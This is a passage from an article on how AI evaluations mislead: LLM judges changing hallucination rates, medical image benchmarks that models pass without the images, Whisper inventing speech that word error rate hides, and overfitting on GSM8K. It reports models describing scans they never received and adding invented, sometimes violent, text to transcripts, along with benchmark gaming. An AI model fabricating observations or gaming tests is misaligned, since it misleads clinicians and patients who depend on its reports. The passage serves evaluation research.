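The choice of judge still changes the rates a lot. Tamber and colleagues used three models as judges of the same responses, 511 from each of three models. The responses were a mix of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions written from business data. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

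| Model being judged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini-high ranges from 5.7% to 18.4%, depending on the judge. Researchers can correct a rate for a judge's errors only if they know how often that judge errs in each direction on similar texts. The ranking of the models varies less than the rates. It changes only with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge, which ranked o3-mini-high above Gemini 2.0 Flash by two responses, so these results show no sign of judges favouring their own work.

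A poor judge can still rank models in the wrong order. Of the 45 pairs that ten models form, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human labels when all three kinds of hallucination counted. Vectara's old leaderboard ordered 16 differently. In 2024, Bao and colleagues found that the leaderboard mostly agreed with the human labels, but several models' places on the leaderboard changed afterwards.

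FaithJudge is also hard to extend. For each new article, people have to mark a new set of summaries, which brings back much of the work that automatic judges were meant to avoid.

### Are reasoning models less faithful?

FaithJudge's results differ from Vectara's new ones, which seem to show that reasoning models summarize less faithfully than simpler ones. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 9.8% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. On Vectara's old leaderboard, R1-0528 had about five times GPT-4o's rate (7.7% against 1.5%). The FaithJudge figures also cover tasks other than summarization, so the comparison isn't exact, but a general weakness of reasoning models should have appeared there too.

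Reasoning models may do badly on the new test because they infer more. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, so a correct deduction that the article doesn't state breaks the rules. A user who wanted a strict summary would be right to object to such a deduction, but it is a different fault from inventing a fact, and Vectara's single rate doesn't separate the two.

Longer summaries could also score worse because they have more chances to contain an error. If every sentence had a 1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a four-sentence summary would have at least one error 3.9% of the time and a 12-sentence summary 11.4% of the time. On the old documents, R1-0528's summaries averaged 139 words and GPT-4o's 78. The new limit of a fifth of the original's length allows thousands of words for the longest articles, so summary lengths can differ more. Counting errors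 per claim as well as per summary would show whether a model is less accurate or only writes more.

### Vectara's interests and other rankings

Vectara sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and the post that announced the harder leaderboard ends by offering both. The company also ranked its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. But much of the evidence against HHEM comes from Vectara's own staff, who worked with university researchers on *FaithBench* and FaithJudge and published results that make HHEM look weak.

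Other rankings agree with Vectara's only in part. Galileo, which also sells evaluation tools, tested 22 models on retrieved documents with GPT-4o as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, according to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, though its hallucination rate on Vectara's old leaderboard was 4.6%, three times GPT-4o's. One reason may be that, in *FaithBench*, the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries was a benign addition. The model ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when all three of the paper's categories counted.

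Newer models also ranked differently in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, where the GPT-5 and Claude series did well at avoiding hallucinations and the DeepSeek series did relatively poorly. On Vectara's new documents, DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to the lead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had hallucination rates above 10%. However, HKU Business School tested factual accuracy as well as faithfulness.

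## Medical image questions that models answer without the image

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test of image understanding without using the image, because the question and options often give the answer away and the grader checks only which option the model chose. A model that picks the right option may also describe an image it never received. In medicine, such a description could affect someone's treatment.

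### How much of a score depends on the image

Testers can check whether a model needs the images by running the test again without them, which is called an image-free baseline. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing gets 25% right. If a model scores 60% without the images and 70% with them, guessing would earn 25 of the 70 points, clues in the text account for another 35, and only ten depend on the images.

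On the scale used above for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the model scores about 47% without the images and 60% with them. If it guesses at random on questions it can't answer, this means it can answer about 47 of every 100 questions from the text alone, and the images let it answer about 13 more, a quarter of the remaining 53.

A ten-point gain from adding the images is a net figure. On a 100-question test, the images may have helped on 20 questions and misled the model on ten others, which only question-by-question results would show. A small gain is also little evidence of whether a model can read images, because even a model that reads them perfectly gains little if the text already gives most answers away.

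### Image benchmarks in 2024

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested whether vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, could answer questions from six popular benchmarks without the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 53.6% with the images and 45.1% without them, compared with 22.1% for random guessing.

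Some questions didn't need their images. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" can be answered without the map, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. The researchers gave eight language models the questions without the images. In two of the six benchmarks, ScienceQA and AI2D, 57.2% and 46.2% of the questions, respectively, were answered correctly by at least six of the models.

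The researchers also suspected contamination. A vision-language model called Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while the language model it was built on scored 25.7%. They took the 17.9-point gap as a sign that Sphinx-X-MoE had seen test questions during its training with images. But the underlying model scored 35.1% when they added two worked examples to its prompt to reduce refusals and formatting problems, so about half of the gap may not be due to leaked questions.

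Their replacement, MMStar, leaves out any question that more than two of the eight language models could answer. People then chose 1,500 questions from the rest. Researchers still use MMStar, for example in *PEAR* (2026), but a filter based on models from 2024 or earlier can't guarantee that today's models need the images.

### Medical quizzes with parts removed or changed

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran stress tests on medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They used quiz cases from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, that pair a short description of a patient with images such as scans or skin photographs. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text of these questions contains few clues, and may ask only "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would get 20% of them right.

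The table shows accuracy with the image and then without it.

| Model | NEJM | JAMA | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

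A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. Four of the five models in the table did much better than chance without the image on questions that need it. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored only 3.4% because it often refused to answer, as a doctor would want it to. A low score without images can therefore come from a cautious model as well as from a well-designed test.

To find out which clues the models were using, Gu and colleagues shuffled the options on the same 175 questions. In another test, they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Finally, on 40 NEJM questions, they swapped the image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer.

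| Model | Shuffled, no image | Shuffled, with image | Four options replaced, no image | Four options replaced, with image | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% → 32.0% | 66.3% → 70.9% | 37.7% → 20.0% | 66.3% → 90.9% | 83.3% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% → 33.1% | 67.4% → 70.3% | 37.1% → 17.1% | 67.4% → 92.6% | 80.8% → 47.5% |
| o3 | 37.7% → 31.4% | 61.7% → 64.0% | 37.7% → 20.0% | 61.7% → 89.1% | 76.7% → 52.5% |
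| o4-mini | 33.7% → 33.7% | 58.9% → 55.4% | 33.7% → 17.1% | 58.9% → 85.1% | 71.7% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% → 0.6% | 46.3% → 46.9% | 3.4% → 2.3% | 46.3% → 84.0% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

The shuffling results are weak evidence that models rely on the position of the options. Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the options were shuffled, and o4-mini's score did not fall. GPT-5's drop is little more than one standard error if we treat the two runs as independent.

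Replacing all four wrong options had a much clearer effect. Without the image, the four models that had beaten chance dropped to about 20% or just below. If the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the original options identify the case. A model may have seen that set of options in training, or it may favour the diagnosis that best fits the others. The replacement removes both clues, so the result can't show which one the models used. With the image, the irrelevant options were easy to rule out and accuracy rose.

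Gu and colleagues also replaced a single wrong option with the word "Unknown". Choosing it would have been honest without the image, but it would have been scored as wrong. GPT-5's image-free accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, which suggests that it mostly ruled out "Unknown" and chose among the remaining options. The paper describes this gain as consistent across models, but o3's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

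Gu and colleagues interpret the drop after the image swap as a sign that models had memorized links between images and answers, though they accept that the new images may have been harder to read. The results after the swap are also evidence that the models use images. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, but it could have scored at most 16.7% if it had ignored the new images and repeated its earlier answers.

In a final test, asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. In some explanations, the models justified correct answers with features the images didn't contain.

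### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A Stanford-led team studied such inventions in *MIRAGE* (2026). They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of replies that did neither.

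Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that all the models described images they had not been given, to some extent, across 20 fields, and that the effect was particularly strong in medical diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a brain scan that didn't exist. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a normal report for a missing chest X-ray, an error that can be as harmful as reporting a disease the patient doesn't have.

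The team then asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. Its answers leaned towards serious conditions. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the model had some reason to assume there was one. But software can record an image as attached even though its upload failed, and a hospital would want the model to notice that the image was missing.

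The wording of the prompt affected the mirage rate. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmarks, raised the rate for nearly all of them. The same models more often responded that the image was missing in their companies' own chat apps than when software called them directly, but this difference disappeared once the prompt mentioned an attachment.

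The preprint had not been peer reviewed when the press covered it in spring 2026, as Tangermann noted in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre When Asked to Diagnose Medical X-Rays*. Later work on other models supports its main finding. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested open models on questions paired with blank or wrong images. Before any special training, the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases, depending on the model.

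### High scores with no image

Invented image descriptions and high scores without images are separate findings. The Stanford team told models in its benchmark runs that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that picked an option without an image was following instructions. Those runs measure how much the text reveals about the correct answers.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the private test questions, it outscored human radiologists and every leading vision-language model they compared it with. Mohammad Asadi, one of the team, told Tangermann that models can use patterns in a question or a whole dataset, and statistics on how common a condition is, even when a person would find the question unanswerable.

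In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus took the X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The result shows that ReXVQA's text contains patterns that predict the answers, but not how much the leading models rely on them. The trained baselines for TruthfulQA have the same limitation.

*MIRAGE* reports more direct evidence from three other benchmarks, which cover microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and academic subjects (MMMU-Pro). The first column of figures in this table is based on the number of questions each model got right without images. The last column gives accuracy with images on a "cleaned" set of questions.

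| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
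| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The paper states that, for every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images added. By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The comparison also ignores guessing, which would score at least 20% on average on MicroVQA because its questions have up to five options. Gemini 3 Pro's score without images is therefore at most about 12 points above chance, a third of what it gains from images.

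Image-free scores also depend on what the model is told. When the Stanford team told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The team suggests that a model uses hidden patterns when it assumes an image is present, but not when it is told to guess without one. The new instruction also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Test designers commonly measure the baseline by asking for a guess, and this result suggests they may underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

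### Removing the questions that text gives away

The team's cleaning method, B-Clean, runs every model under comparison without images and deletes each question that at least one of them answered correctly. Testers can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and remove any others it answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. On the three benchmarks, the team skipped the text-only model and still removed 74% to 77% of the questions.

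Luck may account for much of that. Even if the text contained no clues, three models guessing independently among five options would have a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of producing at least one correct answer to each question. With ten models the chance would be 89%, so comparing more models would leave very few questions.

The remaining questions are also a skewed sample, because every model got them wrong without the image. They therefore include many whose text points to a wrong answer. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA with images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The team warns against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommends using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

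Even that comparison is imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of them, but the new gaps are only 2.0 points on about 500 questions and 1.1 points on about 400, which could easily be chance. However, GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### What a doctor can infer from the text

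Gu and colleagues call it shortcut learning when a model diagnoses pneumonia because a productive cough and a fever often accompany it. But a doctor would also suspect pneumonia from those symptoms before looking at the X-ray. Three clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged JAMA's cases to be mostly solvable from text, so GPT-5's score of 82.9% on them without images may largely reflect sound medical reasoning.

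The Stanford team replies that these benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding, and that a model should ask for a missing image. That is a good reason not to treat the scores as evidence that a model can read scans, but not every correct answer from text is a fault. Doctors could take the same test without the images to show what score is reasonable. If they got 55% right, a model's score of 60% would not be surprising.

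If a model describes a shadow on an X-ray it was never given, the description is unsupported, so it is a hallucination in the usual sense even when the diagnosis is right. *MIRAGE*, however, distinguishes mirages from hallucinations, partly because the final answer can be correct.

The two behaviours may also have different causes inside a model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models and found patterns consistent with two processes. In one, the model acts as though it had an image, and in the other it answers from regularities in the text. The paper suggests that removing clues from the text may reduce only the second.

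### A test that separates inference from invention

A better test would give a model the same case with the correct image, with no image, with the wrong image, and with an image altered so that the right answer changes. The model could reply that the visual evidence it needs is missing. It would also report its inferences from the text separately from its findings from the image, and graders would score each set. With no image, a good reply might name pneumonia as likely from the symptoms and ask for the X-ray. A reply that described the patient's lungs would fail, even if the patient did have pneumonia.

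The altered images matter because a model can answer correctly from memory even when it is given an image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often answer questions about classic visual illusions correctly, then give the same answer after someone reverses the effect in the image. The test also includes matched control images without the illusion. A medical version could change the key finding in some images, which should alter the diagnosis, and an irrelevant detail in others, which should not.

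Tests that use wrong images should choose ones of the same type as the right images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training reduced the rate of unsupported answers to between 2.9% and 18.1%. In all 15 set-ups, the trained models gave the fewest unsupported answers on blank images and the most on wrong images from the same field. A test that used only blank images would have overstated the training's success.

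Graders also can't assume that every answer to a poor image is made up. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded medical images until models became unreliable, then counted how often they still answered. It warns that such an answer may be correct and may still depend on the image.

Published mirage rates, like hallucination rates, have different denominators. *MIRAGE* divides by replies to questions with no image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tests detectors meant to block unsuitable images, divides by all inputs, including valid ones. Three quarters of its inputs are invalid, so a detector that blocks nothing has a rate of 75%, and a reported 30% means 40% of the invalid inputs got through. Neither rate counts wrongful refusals, so a system that refused every input would score zero on both. Testers also need to report how often a system refuses images that contain the answer.

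## Whisper: an average error rate that hides invented speech

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, transcribes most recordings accurately but sometimes adds sentences that nobody said, much as vision models describe images they never received. The standard error rate for speech recognition is an average over all the words in a test, so a few invented sentences hardly change it.

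### What word error rate counts

To calculate word error rate (WER), a program compares the system's transcript with a reference transcript, usually one that a person wrote. It counts the words that the system substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Lower is better. The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words.

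Word error rate counts every error the same, so an invented five-word threat adds as many errors as writing "a" for "the" five times. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a medical test. One model turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", which reverses the meaning but is only one error in six words, or 17%. The same model turned "I feel lightheaded" into "I feel light headed", which is harmless but counts as two errors in three words, or 67%.

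Suppose a test has 1,000 clips of 20 words each, or 20,000 words. System A makes 1,000 ordinary errors, so its WER is 5%. System B makes the same errors but also adds ten invented words to each of ten clips. Those 100 insertions raise its WER to only 5.5%, although 1% of its transcripts contain invented speech. System C doesn't invent any speech, but it mishears 120 more words than A. Its WER is 5.6%, so it ranks below B.

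The choice of test recordings can also hide invented speech. According to *MondegreensEval*, a test built on pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same, models like Whisper have a strong bias toward likely words, which can override unclear audio. During a pause, there is no speech to counteract this bias. LibriSpeech, a widely used test set, consists of audiobook readings, so it has few of the long pauses found in ordinary conversation. Testers can't calculate WER for a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which would be zero.

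### Searching for invented sentences

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked directly for invented speech. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

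The researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, while the transcription of real speech stayed much the same. So they used a program to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the first transcript added an instruction about softened butter, and the second added one about egg wash.

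The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. It appeared in both runs for 125 of them and in only one run for the other 62, so Whisper invented text in about 1.2% of segments per run, on average. The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was identical in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some described violence, and others included made-up names, relationships or illnesses. In one, a sentence about calling the fire department continued with a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged what harm the text could do and didn't trace actual harm to anyone. The 38% also includes milder inventions, such as "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a sentence about Cinderella.

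Whisper invented speech in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap was slightly wider (1.8% against 1.1%) among speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses may explain part of the gap, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. The evidence for this explanation is weaker within each group. Among speakers with aphasia, for example, segments with invented speech were 42.4% non-vocal, compared with 40.6% for segments without it.

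OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the team tried the 187 segments again in December, only 12 still produced inventions.

The same researchers later compared Whisper with five other commercial services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They used transcripts from October 2023, before the update, of 6,185 longer segments from AphasiaBank. They found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 56 segments (0.9%). But Microsoft's service had the highest WER, at 17% for speakers with aphasia and 9% for the control group. A buyer who looked only at WER would have preferred Whisper to Microsoft's service, even though the researchers found no inventions in Microsoft's transcripts.

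Of the 56 segments, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. If each invention added 20 words, they would have raised Whisper's WER for those speakers by about 0.9 points, compared with a gap of five points between the best and worst services.

### Use in medicine

By late 2024, about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems in the US were using Nabla's note-taking tool, which runs on Whisper, according to IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024). These figures came from an Associated Press investigation. Mei and colleagues note that the investigation also found the tool had transcribed over seven million visits. In its guidelines, OpenAI advised caution in "high-risk domains".

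According to Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*, a University of Michigan researcher told the Associated Press that he had found made-up text in 80% of the Whisper transcripts he inspected. This can be consistent with a rate of about 1%, because the 1% refers to clips that averaged ten seconds. Koenecke and colleagues found 312 transcripts with inventions in two passes through nearly 40 hours of audio, or about four per hour. If inventions occurred independently at that rate, about 80% of 25-minute recordings would contain at least one.

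Invented text remains a concern in medical software. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported that all 20 AI note-taking systems the province had approved made at least one error in procurement tests, such as fabricated, incorrect or missing information, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. These systems also summarize the conversation, so some errors may have come from summarizing rather than transcription. About 5,000 physicians in the province use such tools, and officials said they had received no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*.

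### Scoring invention separately

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) proposed a hallucination error rate, the share of all clips whose transcript contains a hallucination. They used GPT-4o mini to judge transcripts from 20 models against the reference transcripts. The rate rose when they added noise and when the speech differed from the audiobooks they used as a baseline. The correlation between how unfamiliar the speech was and the hallucination rate was 0.91.

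The researchers checked the judge against people only on transcripts with a WER above 60%. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the judge detects inventions in otherwise accurate transcripts, where WER is most likely to hide them.

SHALLOW, a benchmark by Koudounas and colleagues, scores wording, sound, grammar and meaning separately. It corrects the odd result in the medical examples by giving the reversed statement about the neck a meaning error of 61 out of 100 and "light headed" a 9. But the wording score, which is meant to capture invented content, is a weighted mix of the same insertions, substitutions and deletions that WER counts. Adding "with magical stones" to a sentence about chess scores 19 out of 100, while a harmless paraphrase, "They came over to eat with us" for "They joined us for dinner", scores 38.

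Human labels avoid some of these problems. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from earnings calls and marked any text in seven models' transcripts that had no basis in the audio. Two people marked each clip, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | WER | Clips with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 37.3% | 29.4% |
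| CrisperWhisper | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 42.9% | 33.7% |
| Canary-1B | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 74.2% | 43.8% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 110.5% | 30.4% |

The rates are far above what users would see, because the team chose clips on which the models disagreed, but they are still useful for comparing models. CrisperWhisper and Parakeet have nearly the same WER, but Parakeet hallucinated in about 50% more clips. Canary-1B-Flash has by far the highest WER but hallucinated in fewer clips than three other models. It got stuck repeating a phrase more often than the others, which can add many words to a single transcript. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%.

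The Canary and Parakeet models come from Nvidia, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues had believed in 2024.

Barański and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of Whisper large-v3's transcripts, giving it the correct text for comparison. It caught 63% of the transcripts with hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged actually contained one. On clips this difficult, a hallucination rate based on that judge could be far from the true rate.

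### Noise, silence and newer models

Hallucination is easier to measure on recordings without speech, because any text the model produces is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test by Barański's group in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on its own test set. The rate can also depend on whether outputs containing only punctuation are counted, and *AURA* (2026) reports it both ways.

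Newer models also invent speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, but its developers also assembled the test. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio, which combine speech recognition with a language model. They seldom hallucinated on VoxPopuli, a set of political speeches, but their hallucination rates reached 20% on CALLHOME, which is noisier.

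Whisper's faults could also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts. But *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, so a model doesn't necessarily inherit the fault in full.

*Calm-Whisper* also reports a change to Whisper that cut hallucinations on non-speech audio by more than 80% without making speech recognition less accurate. A developer comparing the two versions by WER would see no reason to prefer the safer one. Aparin and colleagues cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, but this raised WER slightly. A developer who chose by WER alone would reject that change, just as one who chose by accuracy alone would reject the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried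 on SimpleQA.

### What WER does well, and what it needs beside it

Anyone with a reference transcript can calculate WER in moments, and researchers can use it to compare new systems with old ones. Koudounas and colleagues found that their own scores correlated strongly with WER when WER was low, so on clear recordings it is a reasonable guide to which system makes fewer errors. Invented speech raises WER, and on the HALAS clips WER was moderately good at separating transcripts with hallucinations from those without.

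The comparisons are fair only if testers clean up the transcripts in the same way. Mei and colleagues found that Whisper beat Amazon's service on speech from people with aphasia when filler words and repetitions were left in the transcripts, but lost to it when they were removed.

Testers should therefore publish a WER figure with its cleaning rules and the share of clips that contain invented speech. The test should include enough clips to catch a failure that occurs once in a hundred. People should label the invented speech, or testers should publish the error rates of the automated judge that labels it. Severe hallucinations should be counted separately, because many hallucinations are trivial. In HALAS, each model's ten most common hallucinated phrases, typically ones like "okay" and "thank you", made up 55% of its hallucinations on average. But GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of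 every model's hallucinations as severe.

Testers should also report how often a system produces text when nobody is speaking, and which sounds they tested it on. A rate per hour of audio would make tests with clips of different lengths easier to compare.

All these figures should be broken down by type of speaker. In the study by Mei and colleagues, Whisper's overall rate of 0.9% combines about 1.2% for speakers with aphasia and 0.2% for the control group.

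## GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified: overfitting to public tests

Developers can train models on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems, has been on the web since OpenAI released it in 2021. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in open-source software, and the original fixes are also public. A model may score high on either benchmark partly because it saw the problems or their solutions in training.

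### How a public test leaks into training

People also copy a public benchmark's questions and answers into code repositories, papers and forum posts on the web. To keep these copies out of training data, developers commonly delete documents that share long strings of words with the test. This filter can miss paraphrases and translations.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suggest two ways a model could overfit without a leak. Developers might collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or they might save several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on it. (Companies can gain a similar advantage on LMArena, which ranks models by human votes, by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best.)

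Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, but they can look for the effect. They write new problems of the same kind and difficulty, give both sets to the model, and calculate

gap = accuracy on the public test − accuracy on the new problems

A model that has learned only the general skill should score about the same on the public test and the new problems. If it scores much higher on the public test, that points to overfitting, whatever the cause, provided the new problems are no harder. Both sets also have to be large. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 1.6 points with 1,250 problems in each set, but 5.7 points with 100 in each, which is too large to reliably detect most of the gaps that researchers have found on GSM8K.

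### GSM1k: new problems of matched difficulty

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI applied this method to GSM8K. They commissioned a new set, GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of solution steps and wrote a new one with that number. One new problem is to find the price per share at which Lee, who bought six shares at $40 each, would make a profit of $24.

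Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after this step, and 1,375 of those passed a final quality check. The new problems still tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's. Large numbers are harder for language models, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the answer sizes in the two sets match, which left 1,205.

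GSM1k appears to match GSM8K well. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve few such problems.

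The models with the largest gaps scored about eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, or roughly five standard errors. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models had little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models did much worse on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a case of Goodhart's law.

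The leading models may have had no gap because their training data was carefully filtered, or because they were capable enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

Overfitting inflated Phi-2's GSM8K score, but the model could still solve problems it had never seen. It scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, yet got more than half of the GSM1k problems right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model 25 times its size.

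To find out whether memorization caused the gaps, the team measured the probability each open model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation.) Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, was among the most overfitted models even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

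Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private so that it wouldn't leak too. They promised to release it by June 2025, by which time they expected grade-school mathematics to be too easy to distinguish new models from one another.

### GSM-Symbolic: changed names and numbers

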